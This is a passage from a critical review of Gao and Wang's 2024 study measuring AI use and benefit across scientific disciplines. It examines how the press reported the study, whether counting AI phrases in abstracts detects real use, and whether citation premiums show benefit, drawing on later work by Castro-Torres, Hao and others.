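# How Gao and Wang's study of AI's benefits to scientific research was received and criticised

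## What the study claimed and how it was received

In October 2024 Jian Gao and Dashun Wang, researchers at Northwestern University in Illinois, published *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research* in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. The paper estimates how much each scientific discipline uses artificial intelligence (AI) and how much each could gain from it. Gao and Wang work in metascience, the empirical study of how people do, fund and publish research. Economists had already compared what AI can do with what various jobs require, and Gao and Wang (2024) applied that approach to science.

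### The data, the scores and the findings

Gao and Wang drew mainly on 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that sorts papers into 19 disciplines and 292 fields. They also used 7.1 million US patents, 4.2 million English-language university course syllabi, and a 2017 survey of people with American research doctorates, which gave them the share of women and of each racial group in a discipline. None of the data is later than 2019, so the study does not cover the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

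Gao and Wang used this material to compute two scores for every field and year. The direct AI use score rises when a field's titles and abstracts contain more AI n-grams, which are two- or three-word AI phrases such as "deep learning", and phrases that are common in AI research count for more. The potential AI benefit score is based on verb-noun pairs. They extracted pairs such as "detect object" and "analyse data" from the titles of AI papers and patents to make a rough list of what AI does. They then made a similar list of what researchers in each field do, such as biologists, from the titles of the field's papers. The more the two lists overlap, the higher the score, so a field can have a high potential benefit score even if few of its researchers have used AI.

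Gao and Wang reported that AI use had risen across the sciences, most steeply after 2015. In computer science, the direct AI use score went from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019. Even disciplines with middling scores include fields that use AI heavily, such as nuclear medicine and optometry within medicine. Papers that mention AI attract more citations than other papers in the same field. In 18 of the 19 disciplines, they were more likely to be hit papers, which are the top 5% by citations for their field and year. Gao and Wang also found that, outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, the teaching of AI did not match its use in research. Disciplines with more women or more Black scientists had lower scores on both measures.

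Gao and Wang also found that computer scientists and specialists in the relevant discipline co-wrote about a third of AI papers outside computer science. In engineering, that share rose from 21% in 1990 to 44% in 2019. They saw such teams as one way to make up for the shortage of training.

### From preprint to press

Gao and Wang (2023) used bolder wording when they first posted the work as a preprint, *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, in April 2023. A revision from June 2024 still had a "direct AI impact score", which became a direct AI use score in the journal version. In the preprint, new AI capabilities "play an important role in contributing to" the rise in use since 2015; in the journal they "are associated with" it. The published abstract also omits the citation premium, which the preprint's abstract mentioned. These changes rightly make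 the claims more cautious, because the study is observational and could not show that AI caused any of what it measured. Gao and Wang had already made that point about citations in the preprint's supplement.

It is not clear whether the reviewers asked for the changes. The journal received the manuscript in April 2023 and accepted it in September 2024. It thanks the reviewers Alexander Gates, who co-wrote an earlier study of gender inequality in scientific careers, and at least one other person, who is anonymous. No published reviewer reports or formal comment on the paper in the journal have been found, though either could exist.

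Wang also wrote a less guarded version for policymakers, *Quantifying the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*. This undated two-page brief was for the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a US group that assesses technologies for policymakers. Its counts of 87.6 million publications and 5.3 million syllabi match neither the preprint nor the journal paper, and probably come from an earlier stage of the work. Wang saw "a critical need" to redesign university curricula to teach more AI skills, or to make collaboration with AI experts easier. Wang also wrote that women and underrepresented minorities benefit "substantially less from AI". The journal paper cites a 2023 report by the same network. No later policy report is known to rely on the study.

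Northwestern in effect announced the paper twice on the day of publication, each time with a different main finding. The press release, Northwestern University's *Northwestern study measures benefits of AI in research, reveals potential disparities*, puts the demographic disparities in its headline and the hit papers directly underneath. It quotes only Gao. The article in the business school's magazine, Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), leads with training. In it, Wang calls the mismatch between the supply of AI talent and the demand for it "the crucial insight of the paper." The article quotes both authors and no one from outside the project. It adds that the results were included in a larger report presented at the National Academy of Sciences. That report was quite possibly the network's.

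Other outlets then followed whichever version they had read. Digital Journal's *Study measures benefits of AI in research, yet highlights potential disparities* reworked the press release and opened with hit papers. Gaskell's blog post, *How AI Can Help Scientists Make Breakthroughs*, drew on Kellogg Insight, put skills first and left out women and minorities. Kellogg Insight had reported that the benefits of AI were lower in disciplines with more women and minority researchers, but Gaskell wrote that they were lower in disciplines "where scientists lacked AI skills". Neither Digital Journal nor Gaskell consulted an outside expert.

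The newsletter Complexity Digest also reposted Gao and Wang's abstract without comment. In a sarcastic blog post, *AI: The Key to Academic Fame and Fortune*, Arnold (2024) quoted the release from the science news site Phys.org and mistakenly took the study to be about professors who have software write their papers. Gao and Wang counted mentions of AI in papers up to 2019, and those mentions mostly concern machine learning as a research technique.

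In October 2024, a reader could read about the study in half a dozen places without finding an independent scientist's opinion of it. Anyone who checked the paper carefully would have rejected several of the claims in circulation.

### Percentages that are not a ranking

The clearest case is a list of percentages by discipline. Northwestern University introduced it with "From 2015 to 2019" and listed computer science at 37%, engineering and physics at 24%, sociology at 30% and so on. Digital Journal introduced the same list with "The main disciplines are", as though it showed where AI use was highest.

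The figures come from a narrower test of how much of the recent rise had to do with new developments in AI. Gao and Wang computed each discipline's 2019 score twice, once with the AI vocabulary of 2019 and once with the phrases and weights of 2015. The score using the 2019 vocabulary was 37% higher in computer science, 24% higher in physics, and 22% higher on average across disciplines.

The list does not rank disciplines by how much they use AI. It puts sociology ahead of physics, although Kellogg Insight reports that sociology uses AI roughly half as much. The list doesn't measure growth since 2015 either, because a discipline's AI use can also grow through more frequent use of the old phrases, and both versions of the score include that growth. Kellogg Insight's description of an increase "compared with a hypothetical control" is more accurate, although the word "control" wrongly suggests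 that there was an experiment.

Northwestern also attributed the increases to "the development of new AI capabilities", but the comparison does not support so strong a claim. Suppose that biologists wrote "deep learning" in the same share of their abstracts in 2019 as in 2015, while the phrase became more common in AI papers. The phrase would then carry more weight, and biology's ordinary score would exceed the frozen one even though biology had not changed. Part of the gap therefore reflects what AI researchers write about. For the potential AI benefit score, the gap was only about 5%.

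The release also contains a smaller error about citations. It describes papers that mention AI as drawing a higher fraction of their citations from other disciplines "regardless of discipline", but Gao and Wang found this in only 11 of 19 disciplines.

### The training gap

The evidence for Wang's "crucial insight" is weaker than that phrase suggests. To measure AI teaching, Gao and Wang took syllabi from 2014 to 2018 with at least five references, which they assumed were mostly for graduate or research courses, and calculated the share of each discipline's references that went to AI publications. Across the 17 disciplines with usable data, AI teaching correlated fairly well with the direct AI use score, at 0.694 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When Gao and Wang removed the three most computational disciplines, the correlation fell to 0.493, with a P value of 0.074,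 just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation between AI teaching and potential benefit fell to 0.263. From this they concluded that the supply of AI knowledge in most disciplines "appears to be incommensurate" with what those disciplines could gain from AI.

With 14 data points, a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that no link exists. The 95% confidence interval around 0.493 runs from -0.051 to 0.811, so the data are compatible with no relation and also with a stronger one than that found across all 17 disciplines. Dropping the three disciplines that use AI most also narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation whether or not training plays a role.

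A more basic problem is that a correlation cannot detect a shortage. If every discipline taught exactly half of what its researchers needed, teaching and use would correlate perfectly, but everyone would still be undertrained. The analysis also does not show that education "has lagged", in the sense of falling further behind over time. In Gao and Wang's supplement, the correlation is stronger for syllabi from 2014 to 2018 than for those from 2000 to 2013, which if anything suggests that teaching was coming into line with use. Scientists in most disciplines may well lack AI training, but a survey of what they know and need would test this better than reading lists do.

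Oddly, Gaskell's garbled sentence about lower benefits where skills are lacking sits closer to the 17-discipline correlation than the authors' own conclusion does.

### Who benefits

The demographic finding has a different weakness, which is that it compares disciplines rather than individual scientists. Across the 15 disciplines in the survey data, those with a higher share of women tended to have lower direct AI use scores, with a correlation of -0.555. For underrepresented minorities, a group that includes Black, Hispanic and Native American scientists, the correlation was -0.734. The correlations with potential benefit were similar.

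To get an average score for women, Gao and Wang took each discipline's score and weighted it by the share of women there. Everyone in a discipline therefore gets the same score, so a woman and a man in the same physics laboratory come out equal, whatever either of them does with AI. The result shows that women and minorities are more numerous in disciplines whose papers contain fewer AI phrases. Gao and Wang call this "somewhat expected", since men dominate the technical fields. It may still matter, for instance if funders favour work that uses AI. But most people would understand something different from Gao's statement in the press release that "Women and minorities are benefiting the least", or from the similar line in Wang's policy brief.

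Two figures in the paper also look wrong. Gao and Wang report that Black scientists score 78% lower than white scientists for direct use and 86% lower for potential benefit. These scores are weighted averages across disciplines, so they cannot be lower than the lowest discipline's score. Gao and Wang describe the differences between disciplines in potential benefit as "relatively small", so an 86% gap is very hard to get from them. They may have meant that Black scientists' scores are 78% and 86% *of* white scientists' scores, which would be a much smaller disparity.

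Only one analysis, in Supplementary Note 9, follows individual people. Gao and Wang used software to guess each author's gender and race from their name, and kept only authors for whom the guess was high-confidence. They also required at least ten papers between 2000 and 2019 and a career of at least five years. They counted anyone with three or more AI papers as an AI researcher, starting from the first of those papers. On average, these researchers' share of hit papers rose straight after their first AI paper, but it rose less for women and underrepresented minorities.

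This is better evidence of unequal benefit, because the definition of a hit paper already compares each paper with others from the same field and year. But it compares people before and after they chose to take up AI, and they may have gained new co-authors or a new job at the same time. Guessing race from names is also notoriously rough, and the evidence covers only citations. Gao and Wang describe the career results as "preliminary evidence", but the press coverage left out that qualification.

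### How researchers read it

Gao and Wang argue that AI already benefits science widely but that training has not kept up. They think their scores are, if anything, too low, because AI also helps scientists find information and automate routine tasks in ways that titles and patents don't mention. They recommend more AI teaching in every discipline and more collaboration with AI researchers.

Other metascientists doubt that the study measured the use of AI. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) separate AI engagement, which is any mention of AI in a paper, from AI adoption, which is the use of AI to collect or analyse the paper's data. An essay on the ethics of chatbots, for example, counts as engagement but not adoption. They class Gao and Wang's study among the "word-search" studies, which they argue cannot show whether AI is spreading as a method or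 as a topic. They also call the citation premium "unwarranted", because they see no proof that the extra attention is deserved. Gao and Wang concede a milder form of the first objection in their *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, where they note that the same phrase can mean different things in different contexts.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reflects the same concern about measurement. It uses keywords only to find candidate papers, then classifies how those papers use AI, from off-the-shelf tools to new model designs.

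The critics' summary of the study is a little careless. Castro-Torres and colleagues list it among works limited to a few fields, but it covers 19 disciplines. They also say it shows gender and racial differences in AI use among authors. The press release made the same claim, but the study's averages over whole disciplines cannot support it.

Other researchers accept that AI helps the scientists who use it but worry about its effect on science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, found "consistent professional advantages" for AI users. According to Physics World, they publish about three times as many papers as other scientists and receive almost five times the citations. But Hao and colleagues argue that science as a whole narrows because AI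 draws people towards the areas with the most data, and that the resulting papers prompt less follow-up work by others. Fengli Xu, a co-author, said in e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that many fields go unexplored "if we all climb the same mountains". Gao and Wang's citation premium is consistent with the advantages Hao and colleagues found for individual scientists, but Gao and Wang did not measure how widely research topics were spread, so they could neither confirm nor contradict the claim that science is narrowing.

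These positions overlap. Castro-Torres and colleagues, who approached the subject through measurement, also found AI work concentrated in a few topics. Wang's later results lean the same way. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which grant proposals with more signs of LLM help were closer to ideas that agencies had already funded. At the US National Institutes of Health, such proposals were more likely to be funded, and the resulting projects led to more papers but not to more hit papers.

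## Does counting AI terms detect AI use?

Castro-Torres and colleagues object that a word search cannot distinguish researchers who use AI from those who write about it. How much this matters for the direct AI use score depends on what goes into the score, which is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### From phrases to a score

To build a set of papers that are clearly AI research, Gao and Wang first took every paper listed in the Microsoft Academic Graph under one of five fields: machine learning, artificial intelligence, computer vision, natural language processing and pattern recognition. Microsoft's software assigned these fields based on a paper's overall topic, so a paper can be listed under a field without containing the field's name.

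They extracted all the two- and three-word phrases from the titles and abstracts of these papers and put variants into a standard form. Most phrases in an abstract have nothing to do with AI, so they kept only those that Microsoft's taxonomy lists as topics under the five fields. Some of the remaining phrases were still very generic, so they pruned the list by hand.

For each remaining AI n-gram, they divided the number of times it occurred in AI papers by the number of AI papers. They did the same for the papers of each field, such as biology. The AI frequencies cover papers from 1960 up to the year in question, while the biology frequencies cover that year alone. They then multiplied each n-gram's frequency in AI papers by its frequency in biology papers and added up the results, which gives the dot product of the two lists of frequencies.

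Here is an invented example with only two phrases. "Deep learning" occurs 0.10 times per AI paper and "random forest", a technique that combines many decision trees, 0.05 times. In biology the frequencies are 0.004 and 0.010. The score is 0.10 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.010 = 0.0004 + 0.0005 = 0.0009, or 0.09%.

This score is not a share of papers. The example has 14 mentions per 1,000 biology papers. If each mention is in a different paper, 1.4% of biology papers contain an AI phrase, which is more than fifteen times the score. Likewise, computer science's score of 1.3% in 2019 does not mean that 1.3% of its papers used AI.

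If the two biology frequencies are swapped, so that "deep learning" has 0.010 and "random forest" 0.004, the score becomes 0.0010 + 0.0002 = 0.12%. This is a third higher than before, although biologists mention AI just as often.

Gao and Wang weight the phrases to favour techniques that are central to AI research, but the weights are slow to reflect new techniques. A technique invented last year has hardly appeared in the AI papers published since 1960, so a field that adopts it immediately gets almost no credit for it.

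In the preprint's supplement, Gao and Wang try two other formulas and report that both give results highly correlated with the original. One adds up the field's frequencies without weights, which is a real test. The other divides the score by the sum of the AI frequencies (0.15 in the example). We learn very little from its high correlation, because that sum is the same for every discipline in a given year and dividing by it cannot change how the disciplines compare.

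### Phrases with other meanings

Some phrases on Gao and Wang's list can mean something else outside AI. The 30 most frequent AI n-grams of 2019 include "image quality", "facial expression" and "term memory". The last is evidently a fragment of "long short-term memory", a type of neural network. Psychologists also write about short-term memory and facial expressions, usually in studies that don't use AI.

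Cognitive science and cognitive psychology are among the three psychology fields with the highest direct AI use scores. Researchers there do use AI, for instance to model how people think, so the high scores may be deserved. But the scores might be high even if nobody in those fields had used a neural network. The same doubt applies to nuclear medicine and optometry, two of the medical fields that Gao and Wang single out for heavy AI use, since image quality is an everyday concern in medical imaging. It is unclear how much such phrases add to any of these scores.

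Researchers also disagree about which techniques count as AI, and better software will not settle this. Gao and Wang's list includes "principal component analysis", a way of condensing many variables into a few. Hao and colleagues name it among the AI methods that natural scientists use most, but Castro-Torres and colleagues put it in their dictionary of ordinary statistical methods.

Gao and Wang tested their word search by manually checking whether a sample of 100 papers containing at least one AI n-gram really use AI. They judged 17 to be false positives, a precision of about 0.83. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be between 0.74 and 0.89. The false positives mostly contained rarer AI phrases, which get little weight in the score, so they may distort the score less than the precision suggests. The weighting does not reduce errors in the citation comparison, which treats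 any paper with at least one AI n-gram as an AI paper.

Gao and Wang's test of recall was easier to pass. They checked how many of 100 papers from four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv their approach would find. Of these, 55 already had one of Microsoft's five AI labels, another 33 contained an AI n-gram, and 12 were missed. Gao and Wang put the recall at about 0.87, but among the 45 papers without a label, the n-gram search found only 73%. All 100 papers had also been filed under AI, so their abstracts were likely to mention it. The test did not cover papers in other fields that mention AI only in the methods section, such as a biology paper that uses a random forest.

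### Using AI or writing about it

Gao and Wang anticipated this problem in the preprint's supplement. They wrote that some of the papers they flag may "simply discuss AI", and that searching the methods sections of full texts would be better, but that no systematic collection of these was available.

Castro-Torres and colleagues went further. They point out that researchers who develop AI are also likely to put AI terms in their abstracts. To isolate adoption, they ran some 227 million abstracts and other records through an LLM in two steps. The model first copied out the sentences that describe a study's methods, then listed the methods in them and labelled each as AI or not. An essay on the ethics of chatbots should drop out at the first step, because it doesn't describe any methods.

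Five people then coded 911 abstracts by hand, with three reading each abstract. They settled their disagreements first among themselves and then with the model's answers. Against the final labels, the model had a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 97.9%. Because the model's answers influenced those labels, the fairer comparison is with the labels the coders had agreed on among themselves, which gives a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2%.

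Even this recall is probably an overestimate. The model had already labelled about a third of the sampled abstracts as AI, but such abstracts are a small minority of the whole collection. The AI papers that the model missed are scattered through the much larger remainder, and the sample contains few of them.

Castro-Torres and colleagues also seem to have swapped two error rates. They report 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and conclude that they are unlikely to have overestimated AI adoption. But given its precision and recall, the model must produce more false positives than false negatives. If the figures are swapped, the model tends to overestimate AI adoption in the abstracts.

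Even the human coders agreed on whether a method was AI only about three-quarters of the time. So the classifier, though better than a word search for detecting AI use, is not a definitive standard. Where its results differ from Gao and Wang's, the error is not necessarily theirs.

Castro-Torres and colleagues compared a classifier with a word search for 60 AI terms. The word search consistently found more AI than the classifier in the physical sciences and engineering, and in the social sciences and humanities. They suggest that engineers write about AI methods they are developing, while social scientists comment on AI. The two methods gave similar results until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences. A word search may therefore have worked quite well for medicine over most of Gao and Wang's period, and less well for sociology.

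The two teams also divide by different totals. Gao and Wang count phrases per paper across all papers in a field, while Castro-Torres and colleagues look only at papers that report some method. A philosophical argument usually has no data for AI to analyse, so philosophy's low score is a poor guide to how readily philosophers use AI when they could, though it is a fair measure of how much AI there is in philosophy papers.

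### What abstracts leave out

So far the worry has been that a word search finds too much. Abstracts also leave out a great deal. Castro-Torres and colleagues took about 348,000 full articles from *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that covers many disciplines, and gave the model each article's methods section instead of its abstract. The share of papers using AI methods rose from 2.1% to 7.6%, and the size of the gap varied by domain:

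| Domain | AI methods found in abstracts | AI methods found in full texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Health sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |

Life scientists and health scientists use AI about equally often based on abstracts, but life scientists use it over 50% more often based on full texts. Gao and Wang's score relies on titles and abstracts, so it could distort comparisons between fields in the same way.

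Castro-Torres and colleagues did not check the full-text figures for false positives, and *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly empirical and quantitative work, so they doubt that AI use is this common in science generally.

From the period up to 2019 to the period 2020 to 2024, the share of papers with AI methods more than quadrupled when measured from abstracts but only slightly more than doubled when measured from full texts. The researchers had expected abstracts to mention AI less as it became routine. They suggest that authors now report AI methods in more standard terms, which makes the methods easier to detect. Some of the steep rise that Gao and Wang found after 2015 could likewise come from authors mentioning AI in their abstracts more often, although this comparison mostly concerns later years.

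A keyword count can get the overall share of AI papers roughly right while misclassifying many individual papers. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) searched titles, abstracts and author keywords for 203 AI terms, then used an LLM to label the full texts of the same papers. If the LLM's labels are taken as correct, the keywords found 62.1% of the AI papers (recall), and 79.4% of the papers they flagged were AI papers (precision). The totals were still close, at 9% of papers by keyword and 11% by full text, because the false positives offset some of the misses.

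These percentages do not apply directly to Gao and Wang's study. Bianchini and colleagues used a different keyword list, which includes "virtual reality" and "unmanned aerial vehicle". Their sample was about 121,500 papers whose authors acknowledged using a supercomputer, and such papers are not typical of science. Bianchini and colleagues also told the LLM to count any paper related to AI through "development, application, or discussion". Their test therefore measured engagement with AI, which is broader than adoption, so the keywords' precision for adoption can be no higher than 79.4%.

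Word searches for AI terms are probably less reliable in disciplines that use less AI. The keywords wrongly flagged about 2% of the papers that had nothing to do with AI, which does little harm where AI is common. But in a discipline where only 1% of papers involve AI, as might be true of history, the same error rates would make about three in four flagged papers false alarms.

### Embeddings and trained classifiers

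Embeddings are an alternative to matching exact phrases. They represent words or documents as lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar. Gao and Wang's main analysis counts terms and does not use embeddings. In the supplement, they cite embedding-based methods among other ways to identify AI papers but do not try one. The study relies on embeddings only indirectly, because Microsoft used them to find some of the topics in its taxonomy.

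The supplement does include results for two other definitions of AI research, one based on the 20 most frequent AI n-grams and the other on the four arXiv categories. The disciplines' scores barely changed, which is good evidence that the results do not depend on Microsoft's five labels. Castro-Torres and colleagues' objection still applies, because every version counts phrases in titles and abstracts and would count the essay on chatbots.

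Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, used embeddings in two ways on nearly 80 million papers from 1985 to 2022. First, they improved the list of AI terms. They started with a few obvious terms, added the ten words closest in meaning to each, asked AI experts to remove misleading ones, and repeated the process. The experts removed "convolutional", which has uses in mathematics unrelated to AI, and "ML", which can also stand for millilitre. Duede and colleagues still searched papers for the listed words, and they say they cannot distinguish papers that use AI from those that develop or discuss it.

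They also averaged the document embeddings of the AI papers in each field and year and, separately, those of all the other papers. They then measured how close the averages were to each other and to the AI papers in computer science. In 14 of the 19 other fields, AI papers moved closer to those in computer science over the period. In 16 of all 20 fields, AI papers moved away from the rest of their own field, though usually by only a few per cent. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which AI work spreads through a field without mixing well with the rest.

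The exceptions were philosophy, art, education, linguistics and business, where the AI papers became less like those in computer science. This would be expected if many of their authors were discussing AI in their own discipline's terms, although Duede and colleagues did not test this. In chemistry and materials science, where the similarity to computer science rose by over 40%, adoption of AI is the more natural explanation. The same AI phrase may therefore be a much better sign of AI use in some fields than in others.

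Hao and colleagues did not use a word list. They trained BERT, an older language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences until it could recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They also left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.875 against experts' labels, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The method still partly resembles a word search, because Hao and colleagues found that the parts of a text the model weighted most included terms such as "neural network". Since it reads only titles and abstracts, it will also miss a biologist's use of a random forest if neither mentions it.

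### The trend and the comparisons

The best evidence in Gao and Wang's defence comes from their critics. Castro-Torres and colleagues filtered out papers that merely discuss AI and still found that adoption took off around 2015 in the physical sciences and engineering and around 2016 elsewhere. Hao and colleagues, using a different classifier, found that growth was faster in the era of deep learning than in that of older machine learning. All these studies are limited by their reliance on abstracts, but AI use also rose in the full texts from *PLOS ONE*. The rise is therefore real, though its steepness is less certain.

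The direct AI use score doesn't measure what share of papers used AI, and even a share estimated from abstracts would probably be far too low.

Comparisons between fields are reliable only when the differences are large. Gao and Wang report that disciplines' direct AI use scores differ by up to a factor of about a hundred. Abstracts understate AI use by a factor of three in one domain and nearly five in another. Errors of that size are far too small to put history ahead of computer science, but they could easily reorder disciplines in the middle. The errors also differ in direction. Psychology's score may be too high because of phrases about memory, and too low because its abstracts leave out methods.

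This also weakens the case for a training gap. Random error in the scores tends to lower their correlation with AI teaching, most among the less computational disciplines, whose scores are hardest to tell apart.

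## Do citations and text overlap measure benefit?

Even a word search that found every AI-using paper, and no others, would not show that AI had benefited those papers. To look for benefit, Gao and Wang compare the citations of papers with and without AI n-grams, and the tasks in the titles of AI papers with those in each field's titles.

### The citation premium

On average across the 19 disciplines, papers that mention an AI n-gram are 1.816 times as likely to be hits as papers that do not (95% confidence interval 1.547 to 2.086). About 5% of all papers are hits by definition, so roughly 9% of AI papers are. The ratio is above 1 in 18 of the 19 disciplines.

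The share of citations that come from outside a paper's own field is only 1.069 times as high for AI papers as for other papers (1.015 to 1.124), and the ratio is above 1 in just 11 disciplines. If other papers got 40% of their citations from outside their field, AI papers would get about 43%. AI papers get more citations in total, so they may get more from other fields even where the share is lower, but there is little sign that an unusually large share of their citations comes from other fields.

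Gao and Wang add that the premium is larger in fields that use AI less, and infer that disciplines distant from AI may have much to gain. They correlated a field's direct AI use score with the hit rate of its AI papers (r = -0.378), but that rate must approach 5% as AI papers make up more of the field. If AI papers were always 1.8 times as likely to be hits as the rest, their hit rate would be 8.9% where 1% of papers mention AI and 6.4% where half do. Few fields outside computing have a share near half, so this effect probably explains only some of the correlation.

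It is reasonable, within limits, to treat citations as a sign of benefit. Hit papers are judged against others from the same field and year, so the premium can't come from AI papers clustering in fields where everyone cites heavily. Citations also show that other researchers found a paper worth using, or at least worth mentioning. In the career analysis, researchers' hit rates rose straight after their first AI paper. A fixed difference in talent between AI users and other scientists would not produce that rise, although new co-authors or a new job might. In the preprint, Gao and Wang wrote that they used "impact" to "broadly represent the benefits of AI to science". In the journal they describe their analyses of education and collaboration as "correlational by nature", and the citation comparison is correlational too.

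Each year 5% of a field's papers are hits, whether the field is thriving or stagnating, so if more AI papers are hits, fewer other papers are. A higher hit rate for AI papers may mean that AI helps a paper compete for attention, but it doesn't show whether biologists as a whole learned more.

### Other reasons for the premium

The teams that took up AI first may have had more money, larger datasets and stronger reputations, so their papers might have attracted more citations even without AI. The hit-paper comparison adjusts only for field and year. One test would be to compare teams with similar funding, institutions and past citations. A better one would be to compare teams that won computing time in a lottery with teams that entered but lost. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers in the natural sciences had 1.33 fewer authors on average, or about 19% fewer, which is some evidence against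 the simplest version of this explanation, that AI papers are just the work of big teams.

Fashion could also produce a citation premium, and so could growth alone. Suppose 100 papers on a topic appear one year and 200 the next, and each new paper cites five from the year before. The older papers get ten citations each on average, instead of the five they would have got without growth. AI research grew quickly after 2015, so AI papers might show a premium even if they were ordinary. Two useful checks would be to count only citations from papers that don't mention AI, and to compare AI and non-AI papers on the same narrow topic. Hao and colleagues found higher citations for AI papers from every era they studied, including 1980 to 2014. This suggests something more durable than a passing fashion, although more people will also have read old machine-learning papers because of the later boom.

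Researchers who use a popular tool usually cite the paper that introduced it, so methods papers can collect enormous numbers of citations. A useful tool is a benefit of a kind, but a new statistical test or laboratory technique might earn just as many citations. The fair comparison for a paper that introduces an AI method is therefore a paper that introduces another method, but Gao and Wang compare AI papers with all other papers in the field. Castro-Torres and colleagues separate works that use AI methods from works that use other methods and works that report none. In most fields, AI works were over 20 percentage points more likely than works without methods to have at least one citation within three years. Some of the citation premium in Gao and Wang's study probably comes from comparing papers that have a method with papers that don't.

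Many researchers also use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. If the full texts from *PLOS ONE* are any guide, most papers that use AI are in the comparison group. They make up too little of that group to shift its average much, but their presence there means the citation premium is for papers that mention AI in the abstract, not for all papers that use it. Researchers are more likely to mention AI in the abstract when it is the selling point, and a random forest in the methods section of an ecology paper may earn no extra citations. Someone with full texts could sort papers into those with AI in the abstract, those with AI only in the methods section and those without AI. If the second group had no premium, the extra citations would depend on featuring AI, not just using it.

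### Is the premium "unwarranted"?

Castro-Torres and colleagues confirm in their own analysis of 143 million works that AI papers attract more attention. AI works were the most likely to receive seven or more citations in all but four fields, and those four were all in the physical sciences and engineering. The models adjust for publication type, year and language, but not for the authors' records, the institution or the journal.

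AI works also have higher retraction rates in many fields. Journals usually retract papers because of serious error or misconduct. In every field of the social sciences and humanities, retractions were more common among AI works, and in education the rate reached 12.3 per 1,000. In dentistry it was 0.92 per 1,000 for AI works and 0.44 for the comparison group. The pattern was much less consistent elsewhere, with AI works having the highest rate in six of ten fields in the life sciences and only four of 17 in the physical sciences and engineering.

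Castro-Torres and colleagues call the citation premium "unwarranted" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they write only that it is "not fully clear" that the citation gaps are justified. Their data support only the weaker claim. Even in education, only slightly more than 1% of AI works have been retracted, which is far too few to account for the citation gaps. In most of the physical sciences, AI works have a citation premium but not the highest retraction rate. A few journals that retracted AI papers in large batches could also produce much of the difference in retraction rates, since the models do not control for journal.

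More readers also mean more chances for someone to notice an error. Castro-Torres and colleagues checked for this by looking only at works with at least one citation, and found even larger retraction gaps. But works with at least one citation can still differ greatly in how many people read them. To show that the citation premium is unwarranted, they would need to show that AI papers attract more citations than equally good papers without AI, using a measure of quality that does not depend on attention, such as whether other laboratories can replicate the results.

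The retraction figures are still a problem for using citations to measure benefit. In the social sciences, AI works have both more citations and more retractions, and a hit rate is based only on the citations.

### Gains for scientists and for science

*Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports that Hao and colleagues started from the puzzle that celebrated AI breakthroughs were multiplying while disruptive discoveries were declining. In the final version of their study, published in *Nature* in 2026, AI papers receive 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers, receive 4.84 times as many citations and become project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Much of their citation advantage comes from publishing more, since they receive about 1.6 times as many citations per paper (4.84 divided by 3.02).

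The figures per scientist are more suspect than the figure per paper. For their career analysis, Hao and colleagues divide scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and the productivity figures seem to use the same division. Scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose every paper had a 1% chance of involving AI, whoever wrote it. A scientist with five papers would have about a 5% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 50 papers about a 40% chance. AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI had no effect on productivity.

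Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found the advantage, which they take as a sign that AI itself contributes to it. But the comparison doesn't remove the problem, because each later paper gives a scientist another chance to count as an AI user. The team concedes that it cannot fully identify a causal link.

To measure the breadth of research, Hao and colleagues turned titles and abstracts into document embeddings. They then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. It was also smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar concentration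 when they compared topics. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share about 20 percentage points larger among AI works than among other works.

This evidence doesn't quite show that science is narrowing, because both teams compare AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total by Hao and colleagues' count. AI papers also share terms about neural networks and training data, which probably brings their embeddings closer together even when their scientific questions are very different. A more convincing test would measure the breadth of whole fields before and after AI became common in them.

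The finding about mutual citation can also be read more favourably. An ecologist and a radiologist who use the same image-recognition tool will both cite the paper that introduced it, but they have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues also found that an AI paper and the papers that cite it cover 3.46% *more* ground, on average, than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it. One would expect a popular tool to be used widely by people who have little contact with each other, so these results make the methods-paper explanation of the premium more plausible.

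More papers and citations do not necessarily mean faster progress. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth objects to funders and policymakers who treat AI as "a magic accelerant" without asking what is slowing science down.

### The potential AI benefit score

The potential AI benefit score measures how far AI's list of verb-noun pairs overlaps with a field's, and it does not use citations. Gao and Wang calculate each pair's share of its list, and for AI they average the shares from papers and patents. They use only titles because abstracts contain more noise, and they give less weight to pairs that appear everywhere, using a standard method. They then multiply each pair's share in AI by its share in the field, add up the products, and divide the total by the sum of the squared AI shares.

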